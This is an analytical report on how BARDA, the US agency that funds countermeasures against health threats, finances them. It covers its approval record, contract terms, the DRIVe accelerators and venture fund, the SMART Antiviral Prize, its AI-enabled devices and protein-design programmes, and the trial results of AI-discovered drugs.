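In 2012 HHS set up a programme of three manufacturing centres to make countermeasures quickly in a pandemic, according to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023). Emergent BioSolutions ran one of them in Baltimore, where contamination in 2021 ruined millions of doses of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine. While BARDA was planning the programme's replacement, GAO recommended that BARDA systematically assess the known risks of this kind of manufacturing, and HHS agreed.

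### What the record shows

By May 2022, products supported by BARDA had won 62 FDA approvals, licences and clearances (BARDA, 2022). The total rose to 86 by January 2024, 101 in 2025 and 110 by March 2026. The latest 48 came in less than four years, after the first 62 had taken more than 15.

BARDA also formed more than 130 partnerships against COVID-19, and by 2022 it had supported nearly 100 products for the disease. Some built on its earlier projects. Regeneron used the same technology to develop antibodies against Ebola and then against COVID-19. BARDA had paid for work on an mRNA vaccine against Zika, which helped develop the method later used for a COVID-19 vaccine. That work did not produce a Zika vaccine, so it would not appear in a list of approvals.

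In other ways, the list overstates what BARDA has achieved. Like the list of BioShield products, it leaves out failures. It also counts a cleared diagnostic test the same as a new vaccine, although the vaccine usually costs far more to develop. Many candidates had passed early tests before BARDA chose them, which should raise their success rate whatever BARDA does afterwards.

The cost of each approval is hard to estimate. Dividing BARDA's current funding of $1.8 billion a year by about 12 approvals a year gives roughly $150 million each. But this year's approvals result from money spent years ago, and the calculation omits what NIH and the companies paid. It also includes money that BARDA spends to buy finished products.

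Even an accurate cost per approval would not show what BARDA's money achieved. Suppose BARDA supports 100 products and 30 win approval, but 20 of those would have succeeded with private money alone. BARDA's support then added only ten approvals, each at three times the simple average cost. Products with good commercial prospects, which BARDA's criteria favour, are probably the most likely to succeed without its support.

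Outside reviews can show whether BARDA manages its money properly, but they do not estimate how many products would exist without it. GAO has examined contracting and manufacturing. The HHS inspector general's *Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Oversight* examined whether BARDA had spent its 2018 and 2019 appropriations as Congress intended, and in 2025 the inspector general still listed a recommendation to ASPR as unimplemented. A better test of BARDA's effect would compare the products it funded with similar ones it narrowly rejected.

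### Suppliers, prices and public rights

BARDA's partnerships can leave the country dependent on a few companies. Of the 13 BioShield products listed earlier, Emergent supplies three and SIGA supplies two. BARDA's terms can reinforce this dependence. For the Bundibugyo vaccine, it accepted only developers that had already worked on a vaccine for the same family of viruses and had an established manufacturing partner.

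In an outbreak, that restriction makes sense because a newcomer would take too long. BARDA also said it preferred to back different manufacturing methods to spread the risk, and a product with one customer may not earn enough to support two suppliers. These are good reasons to rely on experienced companies in an emergency, but they are weaker reasons for a narrow supply base in quieter years, when BARDA has time to bring in others.

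Another criticism is that the public pays for development and then pays a high price for the product. In the earlier BioShield example, BARDA could halve the $1 billion purchase price by paying half the development cost. If the company accepts the subsidy and still gets $1 billion, the government has paid for part of the development twice. Reimbursing costs does not prevent this, so BARDA has to negotiate the lower price.

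Defenders reply that companies will stay away if the government tries to control their prices. NIH put a reasonable-pricing clause in its research agreements in 1989 and dropped it in 1995, after concluding that it drove companies away. However, BARDA has obtained at least one price commitment. In 2023 Regeneron agreed that if a new COVID-19 antibody reached the market, its US list price would be no higher than its price in comparable countries. Regeneron was an established partner, and other companies might not accept such a term, but the agreement shows that BARDA can ask for one without necessarily ending the negotiation.

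The public's rights in the results can also be weak. Regeneron's agreement has the same ban on commercial use of its inventions as Genentech's. HHS waived some terms so that Janssen could follow its usual commercial practices. If a supplier stopped making a drug, the government might hold a licence to an improved manufacturing step but not to the older patents on the drug itself.

The usual reply is that a company which has invested its own money for years would not give up those patents for a partial subsidy. This is reasonable, and the stronger data rights in the Bundibugyo call suggest that BARDA asks for more when it expects to pay most of the cost. But outsiders cannot easily check whether the exchange is fair. When HHS released its agreement with Genentech, it blacked out the amounts each had agreed to pay.

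### How the terms suit AI-first companies

An AI-first biotechnology company relies mainly on software to find or design its drugs. It may have promising molecules but no animal laboratory, factory or staff who have taken a drug through FDA review, so BARDA's services could be nearly as useful to it as the money. A portfolio agreement also suits a company that can produce many candidates and expects most to fail. Under the option for a threat "to be determined", BARDA could pay the company to use the same technology on a new virus, if the company had already shown that the technology worked against several others.

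An AI company may worry more about data rights than a traditional drugmaker would. The Genentech agreement's definition of data includes software, source code and algorithms made with the agreement's money. If an AI company signed the same terms and BARDA alone paid for a new version of its model, the government could use that version for any countermeasure. The definition dates from 2018 and does not mention a trained model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. A company whose main asset is its model would want to settle whether the weights are covered before it signed.

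A start-up may also find the payment terms difficult. It has to pay for preparing its proposal, wait months for an answer and perhaps cover part of the research costs. Its investors cannot count on income from the contract's options, and HHS showed how uncertain such funding is when it cancelled mRNA vaccine contracts in 2025. The start-up could avoid some of the paperwork by joining a larger company's team, but it would then have to share the proceeds.

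The maturity rules are a harder obstacle. AI may help a company find an influenza antiviral in months, but the company must still complete a phase 1 trial with money from other sources before it can compete for BARDA's influenza funding.

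## DRIVe, the accelerator network and prizes

BARDA's Division of Research, Innovation and Ventures (DRIVe) funds technology that is too immature or unusual for the main programmes. It opened in 2018 with a focus on sensors and AI-based systems. By 2021 it had contracts with 37 companies, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site for government contractors.

### Why BARDA began funding earlier work

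Under BARDA's maturity rules, a company needs results to qualify for the open call. Many start-ups need money to produce those results, but private investors often want to see them before investing. Gary Disbrow, BARDA's director, told the trade publication PharmaVoice that the agency's awards to start-ups are usually worth less than $1 million. An award of that size can still pay for the one study a company needs before its first large round of private investment.

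Other technology does not fit the main programmes because it is not a product against a particular threat. Software that designs antivirals, for example, may eventually lead to many drugs but cannot itself go through a phase 1 trial. It fits under BARDA's *AOI #20 DRIVe Forward*, one of the division's calls for proposals, which covers ways to detect unknown threats, improve patient care, and develop, test and distribute countermeasures.

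Because DRIVe's awards are small, BARDA can also afford for many of them to fail. In September 2026 it gave Scynexis a $214 million contract to develop a treatment for invasive fungal infections (Russo, *Scynexis bags $214M BARDA contract for antifungal development*, 2026). The same money would pay for about 285 DRIVe awards of $749,000, the limit under the division's short application. If only one in 50 led to a product worth developing, BARDA would spend about $37 million to find each one, not counting the cost of late trials and manufacturing.

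### The EZ-BAA

DRIVe's short application is called the EZ-BAA, after the Broad Agency Announcement that governs BARDA's main open call. A company writes a technical abstract and a cost proposal of up to 2,000 words each, according to the Science Center's *BARDA DRIVe Accelerator*. A start-up with five employees could write these far more easily than the full proposal the main call requires.

BARDA's EZ-BAA notice runs until November 2027, but it had no open topics in May 2026, according to Granted AI, a website that lists grants. BARDA opens topics by amending the notice, so it could reopen the call without issuing a new one. While no topics are open, a young company has to approach DRIVe through an accelerator, a prize or the venture partnership.

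### The accelerator hubs

An accelerator helps start-ups with advice, contacts and sometimes money. BARDA's first network had 13 accelerators, whose main job was to find promising companies. The University of Massachusetts received $500,000 over five years to take part, as Hafer, Buchholz and colleagues reported in *A multi-institutional partnership catalyzing the commercialization of medical devices and biotechnology products* (2021). At $100,000 a year, that could pay for someone to look for companies but not for developing a drug.

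BARDA has since reorganised the network into five specialised hubs, which AUTM, an association for people who license university inventions, lists as follows.

| Hub | Operator | Field |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL | Start2 Group | Drugs and vaccines |
| VANGUARD | BioTools Innovator | Enabling technologies, such as drug-discovery software |
| SPARK | Children's National Hospital | Children and other special populations |
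| Paratus | MATTER | Digital health tools |
| I-CREATE | University Lab Partners | Diagnostics and medical devices |

BARDA pays each operator under an other transaction agreement. The operator finds, reviews, advises and funds companies, so a start-up can deal with the hub instead of a federal contracting office. BARDA also expects the hubs to fund and test products quickly in an emergency, according to HigherGov's *BARDA Accelerator Network 2.0* (2026).

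The help ranges from mentoring to funding. VITAL (2024) described a free programme of weekly mentor meetings, which gives companies no money and takes no shares. Separately, it offered awards for six-month projects, paid at agreed milestones. A VITAL project could therefore finish before BARDA had completed the reviews for its main call.

VANGUARD chose Model Medicines, a company that uses AI to look for antivirals, as one of ten participants. *Model Medicines Selected for BARDA VANGUARD* (ONeill) lists the benefits as regulatory, scientific and operational expertise. The company would still have to pay for its laboratory work.

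In late 2026, VITAL was running a large antiviral prize, and VANGUARD was taking applications for an AI track until 31 December, according to Granted AI. The diagnostics hub was less settled. In March, BARDA had advertised for an operator to fill a vacancy there and wanted the work to start by 30 September.

Blue Knight is a separate programme that BARDA runs with JLABS, Johnson & Johnson's network of laboratories for start-ups. Blue Knight had supported 46 companies by about mid-2024, when Disbrow spoke to PharmaVoice. It is less clear whether the programme was still admitting companies in late 2026.

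### Taking equity with public money

The 21st Century Cures Act allowed HHS to use venture capital methods for the first time, according to Virginia Bio's *BARDA seeks nonprofit partner for BARDA Ventures*. In 2021, BARDA chose the Global Health Investment Corporation (GHIC), a non-profit investor, as its partner. BARDA planned to provide at least $50 million over five years and possibly $500 million over ten, according to UTMB's *HHS launches first venture capital partnership to develop transformative technologies* (2021). GHIC had to raise at least one dollar from other investors for each dollar from BARDA, BioCentury's *BARDA is venturing into global health security* reported.

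Under an ordinary contract, BARDA pays for particular work and has no share in the company's profits. GHIC instead uses BARDA's money to buy part of a company through its Global Health Security Fund. If the company fails, the investment is lost. If GHIC later sells its stake at a profit, it reinvests BARDA's part of the proceeds in other companies, so the same public money may fund several attempts.

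GHIC (2026) puts total commitments to the fund at $353 million. If the matching rule applies to the whole amount, BARDA's share is at most about $176 million. GHIC announced the fund's launch in May 2026, so this instrument is still operating. The other investors include the drugmaker Eli Lilly and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccines (Sachs-Wetstone, 2026, *Research roundup*).

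Venture funding is poorly suited to countermeasures without a commercial market, because investors need to sell their shares at a profit. GHIC therefore looks for companies whose leading product has such a market, so the fund is unlikely to produce another smallpox drug. It accepts that grants work better where no such market exists.

It could, however, redirect a company that already has good commercial prospects. Under a strategy GHIC calls a "nudge", it invests in a promising technology and encourages the company to develop a health security use as well. An AI company that designs cancer drugs might, for example, add an antiviral programme. In 2024, GHIC and BARDA also began a four-year, $20 million grant programme for research too early to attract investors, in which they take no shares.

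### The SMART Antiviral Prize

BARDA launched the SMART Antiviral Prize in February 2026. Start2, which also operates VITAL, administers it. Entrants must develop a drug that works against several viruses in one family. The drug must be a small molecule, a type that patients can often take as a pill. The prize covers two families: Flaviviridae, which includes dengue, Zika and West Nile, and Togaviridae, which includes chikungunya. The FDA has not approved a broad-spectrum antiviral for either family, according to ASPR's *BARDA Launches $100 Million Prize Competition to Spur Innovation* (2026).

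Related viruses often share parts that change little from one species to the next. A drug that targets one of those parts might also work against a related virus that nobody has yet seen in people.

The prize has four stages. Under the draft requirements, a drug should halve viral activity against every virus in a test panel at a concentration of 1 micromolar or less, and ideally at 0.1 micromolar. It should work if treatment starts within 48 hours of the first symptoms, or preferably as late as five days after them. These requirements come from a copy of the prize's provisional rules on Granted AI.

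| Stage | What a team must show | Prize money |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | A convincing plan, with evidence that the target is suitable | $22.5 million, shared by nine winners |
| 1: Hit-to-lead | A group of related compounds that repeatedly stop the viruses in cells, with early data on safety and absorption | Up to $52.5 million |
| 2: Lead optimisation | A better compound that works in animals | Not announced |
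| 3: Preparation for trials | Toxicology, manufacturing plans and a complete application to begin human testing | Not announced |

If BARDA awards all the money for the first two stages, $75 million of the $150 million will remain for the last two. At launch, Stage 1 offered six awards of $6 million each, according to Apadula in *The SMART Antiviral Prize*. The provisional rules now allow seven awards of up to $7.5 million each.

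In the concept stage, judges scored written plans and expected to invite the top 15 applicants to present by video. They considered the scientific case, the path to a clinical trial and the team's ability to carry out the work. Of the nine winners ASPR named in August, six are working on Flaviviridae and three on Togaviridae. Seven are universities, hospitals or non-profit research institutes, including Stanford, Emory and Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center. The other two are companies, Neomorph and Shionogi.

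That list of winners is rather conventional for a competition that Start2 promoted as a way to lower barriers for newcomers. But a start-up may be working with one of the winning institutions, and a company with a candidate already in preclinical development can enter directly at Stage 1.

BARDA wanted AI specialists to take part, and Start2 Group (2025) presented the prize as a "use case" for AI-enabled drug discovery. At least two AI companies advertised for partners on the prize's website. GiwoTech, which simulates how proteins move, wanted access to a high-containment laboratory. Allegheny Biosciences, which uses AI to generate molecules, wanted virologists who could test them.

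ASPR named the winning teams and their virus families but not their methods, so it is unknown how many rely on AI. The published judging criteria give no credit for AI in itself, but entrants can support a concept with computer predictions, which helps companies without a laboratory. In Stage 1, those companies will need results from tests on live viruses.

### A staged prize compared with a contract

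Most BARDA development contracts reimburse costs, whereas the SMART prize combines advance funding with payment for results. Concept winners receive $2.5 million toward their Stage 1 research, but any team that enters Stage 1 must produce the required data before it can win more.

The table compares three ways of funding a hypothetical team that needs $4 million to complete Stage 1 and has a 30 per cent chance of success. Success is assumed always to bring the full $7.5 million.

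| Funding | Team's own spending | Team's average result | Government pays if the team fails | Government pays if it succeeds | Government's average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract covering all costs | None | Breaks even | $4 million | $4 million | $4 million |
| Stage 1 prize alone | $4 million | Loses $1.75 million | Nothing | $7.5 million | $2.25 million |
| Concept award and Stage 1 prize | $1.5 million | Gains $0.75 million | $2.5 million | $10 million | $4.75 million |

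If the prize were the only funding, a team with these odds would lose money on average and should not enter, even though this option looks cheapest for the government. Adding the concept award makes entry worthwhile. BARDA then pays more on average than it would under a contract, but loses less when the team fails.

The real competition is harsher than the example because Stage 1 is partly a race. Teams can submit data from early 2027, and reviewers will take submissions in the order they arrive. A team that meets the higher of two standards receives an award as soon as reviewers validate its data, as long as awards remain. A team that meets only the lower standard generally has to wait until the end, when the money may have run out.

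The rules reserve three of the seven awards for concept winners. Even if all nine concept winners succeed and no outsider does, at least two will receive nothing further in this stage. In the example, if a successful team had a 60 per cent chance of collecting an award, the average value of the prize would fall to $1.35 million, less than the $1.5 million the team must spend. Even a concept winner might then decide not to continue, though it might go on if it expected to sell the drug or win a later prize.

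This arrangement favours entrants that already have laboratories or cash. A university can use existing staff and equipment, and Shionogi can absorb a loss. An AI start-up may find compounds faster than either, but it must pay an outside laboratory months before any prize money arrives. A contract would suit it better, if it could get through the application and meet the maturity rules.

Prizes let BARDA pay for a good antiviral without deciding in advance whether AI, conventional chemistry or a mix of the two is the best way to find one. The drawbacks are that several teams may test similar compounds and that the losers have to cover their own costs.

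A contract can also carry a successful project further, because BARDA can exercise an option for the next phase with the same company, whereas a prize winner has to compete again at each stage. The SMART prize stops when a drug is ready to enter human trials. If BARDA applied its phase 1 requirement for influenza antivirals to these drugs, even the final winner would need private money or another award to meet it.

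Winning a prize also does not guarantee a purchase, because BioShield is ordinarily limited to listed threats. Dengue and chikungunya already have patients, so drugs for them have a better chance of commercial sales than a smallpox treatment. A company would still have to judge how many of those patients, or their governments, could pay.

### What has come of the early funding

Disbrow said Blue Knight's 46 companies had raised more than $933 million from private investors because the government had reduced the early risk. The average is about $20 million each, although a few large investments could account for most of the total. As with BARDA's list of approvals, some of this success would probably have come without its help. Disbrow also said that some of the companies had products on the market, but did not say how many.

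In a 2024 presentation, VITAL reported more than 130 graduates of its accelerator programme and 13 "exits", which usually means sales or stock market listings. At the University of Massachusetts incubator, 18 companies had been bought or had outgrown the premises by 2021, while six had failed. Hafer and colleagues date the incubator to 2008, ten years before DRIVe, so BARDA can take little credit for those results.

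An older $108 million fund that GHIC started with the Gates Foundation in 2012 has supported 16 products that won approval. This is a good sign about GHIC as a manager, but that fund invested in health products for poorer countries, and many of those products had large, predictable buyers such as vaccination programmes.

These figures mostly measure whether companies survived and attracted investors. They do not show how many DRIVe-backed technologies moved into BARDA's main programmes, won FDA approval or ended in a government purchase. A company can raise $100 million and then drop its antiviral to work on cancer, which would be a success for Blue Knight's investors but a loss for BARDA. To distinguish these outcomes, BARDA would have to track each funded technology separately from the company that owns it.

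## What BARDA funds that uses AI

BARDA pays for medical devices that contain AI, such as a camera that assesses burns. Most of the AI money it has publicly committed is for these devices. It also wants to use AI to develop other countermeasures faster, and has offered one small programme for this, RAPID, and asked companies for information about another possible one. The SMART Antiviral Prize is open to AI companies but does not require anyone to use AI.

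### Devices under contract

The largest of these projects is DeepView, which photographs a burn and uses AI to predict which parts will heal without surgery. A nuclear explosion could burn thousands of people in a region with few burn specialists. DeepView could help other doctors there decide who needs a skin graft.

Its maker, Spectral AI, has worked with BARDA since 2013 and won a BioShield contract worth up to $150 million in September 2023, according to the financial news site MarketBeat. In 2026, Spectral AI announced $31.7 million from BARDA for extra features, on top of the $54.9 million already committed. The company is adding $9.7 million.

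Spectral AI finished a validation study of its DeepView system in March 2025. Over 15 months, it collected data on 164 adults and children at 15 US burn centres and emergency departments. Its management says DeepView "significantly outperformed" burn physicians' judgement. The FDA (2026) completed its review on 21 May and classified the system as an aid to the clinician's assessment.

More accurate assessment should lead to better treatment, but Spectral AI has yet to demonstrate this. It planned to begin studying in late 2026 whether DeepView makes surgery more precise and shortens hospital stays. Its second-quarter results, *Company Continues to Advance Towards First Commercial Sales of the DeepView® System* (2026), describe the first commercial sales as still ahead.

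A newer contract supports FloPredict, software meant to detect internal bleeding before a patient goes into shock. Pennic (2026) reports in *BARDA Awards Flosonics Medical Up to $70M to Expand Wearable Ultrasound* that the developer, Flosonics Medical, will receive about $15 million at first. The contract could reach about $70 million if the company meets every milestone and BARDA exercises every option.

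FloPredict will analyse signals from FloPatch, a wireless ultrasound sensor that sticks to the neck and measures blood flow to the head. The FDA has cleared the sensor, and more than 30 US hospitals have used it on over 13,000 patients. Doctors there mostly used it to decide how much fluid to give people with severe infections or very low blood pressure. Their experience suggests that the sensor is practical, but it is weak evidence that the new software will recognise bleeding.

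BARDA also supports a blood test from Ad Astra Diagnostics that detects the body's response to an infection instead of the pathogen. An analyser photographs the cells in a small blood sample, and AI assesses their shape. White blood cells are the most informative, because their numbers and types change when the body fights an infection. The test takes less than three minutes, according to ASPR's *Ushering in a New Era in Ambulatory Care*.

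This approach is threat-agnostic, so the test could help show how ill a patient is during an outbreak of an unknown disease. But doctors would need a different test to identify the pathogen and choose a drug.

The FDA cleared the test, QScout RLD, in late 2023 through the 510(k) route, which generally requires a company to show that its device is as safe and effective as one already on the market. Ad Astra is now preparing a fuller blood count on a smaller, tougher analyser for places such as ambulances and rural clinics. It is also extending the AI to detect the early stages of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. More than 85 per cent of sepsis cases begin before the patient reaches hospital, so an earlier test could save time.

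ASPR does not give the size of the award or the test's accuracy, which will matter greatly for sepsis. Suppose ambulance crews test 1,000 people, 50 of whom have sepsis, and the test is right for 90 per cent of those with sepsis and 90 per cent of those without. It would flag 45 patients with sepsis and 95 without, so only about a third of those flagged would have the condition. A hospital could tolerate that on a normal day, when doctors can examine everyone again, but probably not in a disaster with too few beds.

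### Faster antibodies for diagnostic tests

Many rapid tests, including the home tests for COVID-19, rely on antibodies that stick to part of the pathogen. Developers have traditionally obtained these by immunising animals and screening the antibodies they produce. For a new pathogen, conventional methods can take a year or longer, according to BARDA's *Rapid Antibody Production for Immunoassay Diagnostics* (2026), the call for proposals for RAPID. BARDA wants a US-based system that can produce purified antibodies from a pathogen's genetic sequence within weeks.

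BARDA first asked companies about the problem in November 2025, according to Everglade's *BARDA’s RAPID RFI for Next-Generation Antibody Design through Production* (2025). It issued the call through the RRPV consortium in April 2026. It expects to spend $15 million to $20 million over about two years on up to five or six awards, averaging $2.5 million to $4 million each. By comparison, Sapphiros (2026) announced in July that it had won $12.4 million through the RRPV to develop rapid molecular tests for biological threats.

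The call mentions AI-enabled design alongside better antibody libraries and automated screening, so a team could win without relying mainly on AI. A team could also offer another kind of binding protein instead of an antibody. The first application was five pages plus a one-page summary, but it had to include laboratory data on every major part of the system, so a company with only computer predictions would not have qualified.

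BARDA excluded antibodies for treatment from RAPID, along with vaccines, complete test kits and clinical studies. An antibody in a test has to recognise its target reliably, while one used as a treatment must also be safe and do something useful in the body, such as stop a virus from entering cells. Leaving treatments out makes the task more realistic for a small budget, but RAPID will produce only an ingredient, which another company would still have to build into a test that satisfies the FDA.

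BARDA planned for the work to start in the last three months of 2026. It does not appear to have announced any RAPID awards by early December, so the $15 million to $20 million remains on offer.

### How AI designs a binding protein

Software can derive the sequences of a pathogen's proteins from its genome, and models such as AlphaFold can predict the proteins' three-dimensional shapes. Designers then choose a protein that a test could detect in a patient's sample and a patch on its surface where the new protein can bind. Ideally, related pathogens lack that patch, so they will not cause false positives.

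A generative model then proposes proteins that fit. Watson, Juergens and colleagues (2023) described one influential method in *De novo design of protein structure and function with RFdiffusion*. Their model starts with a random arrangement of protein fragments and adjusts it step by step until it forms a plausible backbone next to the target. Another model chooses a sequence of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, that should fold into that shape. The designers then run each design through a structure predictor and discard any protein that is not predicted to fold properly or bind in the right place.

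These programs can produce thousands of candidates, but only a laboratory can show which ones work. Scientists order DNA that encodes the best designs and put it into cells, which make the proteins. After purifying them, the scientists measure how tightly each one holds its target. The standard measure is the dissociation constant, Kd, which is the concentration of target at which half of the binding sites are full:

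share of binding sites filled = L ÷ (L + Kd)

L is the concentration of unbound target in the sample, and a lower Kd means tighter binding. If L is 0.1 nanomolar, a protein with a Kd of 1 nanomolar has about 9 per cent of its sites filled. A protein with a Kd of 0.1 nanomolar has half of them filled, so it can detect much smaller amounts of the pathogen.

A protein used in a good test must bind tightly to its target but not to related organisms, remain stable in storage and be easy to make in quantity. Many tests also need a pair of proteins that attach to different parts of the same target, one to hold it in place and the other to carry a visible label. Two proteins that each work well alone may interfere with each other. Designers use the results of these experiments to improve the next round of candidates.

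Part of this process was already fast enough for RAPID in 2025. In *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* (2025), Chai Discovery reported going from AI design to laboratory results in under two weeks. It tested up to 20 antibodies, or smaller versions called nanobodies, against each of 52 targets. About 16 per cent of the designs bound to their target, and half of the targets had at least one design that bound.

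If every design had the same 16 per cent chance of success, all 20 designs in a batch would fail only about 3 per cent of the time. Chai found no successful design for half of its targets, so some targets must be much harder than others. In an outbreak, developers may have few suitable proteins to choose from, and the easiest one to bind may not be the best one to detect. The average success rate is a poor guide to whether a system will work on the next pathogen.

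### RAPID's two trials

BARDA will choose the pathogens for RAPID's tests, so teams cannot present only their easiest cases. In the first phase, each team builds its complete system and tests it on the genomes of three organisms, which may be viruses, bacteria or fungi. Laboratories can handle the three organisms at biosafety level 2, the containment used for moderate hazards.

The teams must show that their proteins work in a standard test format. One likely choice is ELISA, a laboratory test that usually reveals the target through a colour change. The teams must also measure the smallest amount of the target their proteins can detect, and test the proteins on at least one type of sample that doctors would take from patients. BARDA will compare the teams mainly on how well the proteins perform, but also on how quickly the teams deliver them.

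The second phase is a timed sprint against a single organism that requires biosafety level 3, the containment for germs that can cause serious or fatal disease when inhaled. BARDA will disclose the performance standards at the start of the sprint, and an independent laboratory will verify the results. Teams should allow three months for this check, which BARDA will not count toward their time.

Four organisms are enough to expose an unreliable system but too few to measure reliability precisely. A system that works on half of all pathogens would have about a 6 per cent chance of passing all four tests, while one that works on 90 per cent would still fail at least one test about a third of the time. BARDA may later pay for more sprints to support real diagnostic projects, and their results would give it a better estimate of reliability.

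### The request for filovirus drugs

On 18 May 2026, three days after Congo confirmed the Bundibugyo outbreak, BARDA asked companies how they would use AI to find drugs against filoviruses, the family that includes the Ebola and Marburg viruses. It was interested in small molecules, none of which is approved to treat these infections. The two approved Ebola treatments are antibodies that patients receive through a drip. A pill would be easier to store and give out in remote areas.

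BARDA's *AI-Enabled Discovery of Broad-Spectrum Small-Molecule Inhibitors for Filoviruses* (2026) is a request for information. It offers no funding and does not commit BARDA to a later competition. If BARDA holds one, it expects to cover work from the first AI designs to tests in small animals.

AI could be particularly useful here because work with live filoviruses requires laboratories at the highest level of containment, which are scarce. Models can predict which molecules are likely to bind to a viral protein, whether they might be toxic and whether chemists could make them, so researchers need to test far fewer compounds. BARDA asked companies to provide evidence that their predictions are accurate and to explain how they use laboratory results to retrain their models.

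A drug would have to work against Ebola, Sudan and Marburg viruses. BARDA did not name Bundibugyo virus, even though it was the one spreading at the time. A drug that worked against all three would have a good chance of working against Bundibugyo too, because it is more closely related to Ebola than Marburg is. BARDA would prefer a drug that also works against more distantly related viruses.

BARDA also asked whether it should specify which part of the virus to attack. If every team attacked the same protein, BARDA could compare their results more easily, but all the teams might fail if that protein was a poor choice. One existing class of drugs imitates the building blocks that filoviruses use to copy their genetic material. These drugs can stop the viruses, but some have been too toxic or too weak, or have not lasted well in the body. AI might help chemists find a better version, or it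 might be more useful on a less-studied target.

Companies originally had until 17 June to reply. ASPR's Business Center, which lists open notices, gives 17 July, so BARDA may have extended the deadline. BARDA does not appear to have issued a call for proposals by early December. The five-year estimate that ASPR published in July includes work on small molecules that could treat several or all filoviruses, so the idea remains in the agency's plans.

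For the outbreak itself, BARDA sought vaccines based on the technology behind ERVEBO. This was reasonable, since a drug search that began in May had little chance of helping patients in the same outbreak. Its results would be useful in a later outbreak, so the end of the emergency is a poor reason to drop the search.

### How AI-discovered drugs do in trials

BARDA would fund this search before anyone knows whether AI-discovered drugs are more likely to work in patients. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues, 2024) gives an early estimate, based on a count of molecules from AI-focused biotechnology companies that had completed trials by the end of 2023.

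| Trial stage | Main question | Successful molecules | Success rate | 95 per cent range for a sample this small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Is the drug safe enough to continue? | 21 of 24 | 88 per cent | 69 to 96 per cent |
| Phase 2 | Does it appear to help patients? | 4 of 10 | 40 per cent | 17 to 69 per cent |

The phase 1 rate is well above the industry's historical average, while the phase 2 rate is about average. AI may be good at designing molecules that the body tolerates but not yet better at choosing what those molecules should target. The phase 2 sample is too small to rule out either a large improvement or a decline. The figures also predate the most recent AI models, and drugs designed with those models have had little time to complete trials.

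A higher success rate in phase 1 would still be valuable. In the earlier BioShield example, a product with a 30 per cent chance of success needed a purchase worth $1 billion above its production cost. Suppose the product had a 60 per cent chance of passing phase 1 and a 50 per cent chance of passing everything after it. If AI raised the chance of passing phase 1 to 88 per cent, the overall chance would be 44 per cent, and the amount needed above production cost could fall to about $680 million.

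BARDA would see less of this benefit in projects it joins after phase 1. More candidates would reach BARDA, but each would have the same chance of success from then on. Antivirals may do better in phase 2 than the average AI-discovered drug, because researchers can check in the laboratory whether a compound stops the virus, while many chronic diseases have no equally direct test. But a drug that works in cells can still fail in a patient who receives it too late.

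The best-known example of an AI-discovered drug is rentosertib, which Insilico Medicine developed for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico used AI both to choose the target protein and to design the molecule. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025) reported a 12-week phase 2 trial with 71 patients in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*. The trial mainly tested safety but also measured how much air patients could breathe out after a full breath.

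The 18 patients on the highest daily dose gained an average of 98 millilitres, while the 17 on a placebo lost an average of 20. The difference is encouraging in a disease that normally gets worse. But because the groups were so small, the true change on placebo could plausibly have been anything from a loss of 116 millilitres to a gain of 76, which overlaps with the range for the drug.

Insilico announced in September 2026 that it had given rentosertib to the first patient in a phase 3 trial. A good result would show that AI can help find both a new target and a drug that works on it. It would be weaker evidence of AI's value for antivirals, where scientists often know which viral proteins to target and have more trouble finding a safe molecule that works against several viruses.

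### AI's place in the budget

BARDA's AI projects differ greatly in how firm the money is.

| Project | Use of AI | Status in early December 2026 | Known funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepView | Assesses burns | Awarded | $54.9 million, then $31.7 million in 2026 |
| FloPredict | Detects internal bleeding | Awarded | About $15 million, with a maximum of about $70 million |
| QScout | Reads blood cells | Awarded | Amount not published by ASPR |
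| RAPID | Can help design binding proteins | Offered | $15 million to $20 million in total |
| Filovirus drugs | Would help find small molecules | Information requested | None |

RAPID's two-year budget is less than 1 per cent of BARDA's $2.148 billion in funding for fiscal 2025. BARDA's $214 million contract with Scynexis for one antifungal treatment is worth more than ten times RAPID's budget.

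The known awards for DeepView and FloPredict total about $102 million. Over the three years since the DeepView contract began, that averages $34 million a year, or 1.6 per cent of the 2025 budget. The true share must be higher, because this total omits the Ad Astra award and any small awards from DRIVe. Companies with ordinary BARDA contracts may also use AI in their research without describing the contract as an AI project.

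The vaccine funding in BARDA's open call is hard to count as AI funding, because AI companies and companies that use conventional design could both compete for it. None of the larger AI awards listed here is for a vaccine.

A low share may be reasonable, because drug companies already have good reasons to pay for AI and Congress created BARDA mainly to cover later and more expensive work. But a company that uses AI to find cancer drugs has little reason to use it against Marburg virus unless somebody pays. A few million dollars from BARDA could change what such a company works on, but would cover only a small part of a late-stage trial.

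In the five-year estimate, BARDA says it also plans to invest in wearable devices, AI-enabled digital tools and AI methods that speed up countermeasure development. The estimate includes these in a category of threat-agnostic and multi-threat work that would need $22.46 billion across HHS, but gives no separate figure for AI.

The strategic plan that ASPR adopted for fiscal 2026 to 2029 is more cautious. One objective calls for AI "where proven effective" to improve threat assessment and patient care, but does not mention drug discovery. The condition is sensible for a device like DeepView, which a company can test on 164 patients in little more than a year. It is much harder for a drug-discovery system to meet, because its first drug may take many years to complete trials. BARDA would have to accept earlier evidence, such as success against pathogens that the developer did not choose, which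 is how it intends to test RAPID.

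## The steps that AI does not shorten

Even if AI could design a vaccine in an afternoon, a company would still have to make it, test it and get it to people. Laboratory and animal tests come first, to check that the vaccine looks promising and is safe enough to try in humans. Human trials usually run in three phases, with fewer than 100 healthy volunteers in phase 1, up to a few hundred people in phase 2, and sometimes many thousands in phase 3. The FDA then reviews the results. Factories make the vaccine in bulk and seal it into vials, and health workers distribute it. The vaccine protects a population only if enough people agree to take it.

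### How long the COVID-19 vaccines took

Developing a vaccine can take ten years or longer, according to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2020). *Advancing development of medical countermeasures* (Johnson, White and Disbrow, 2022), an article written largely by BARDA officials, notes that the fastest vaccine before COVID-19 took four years from the collection of virus samples to approval.

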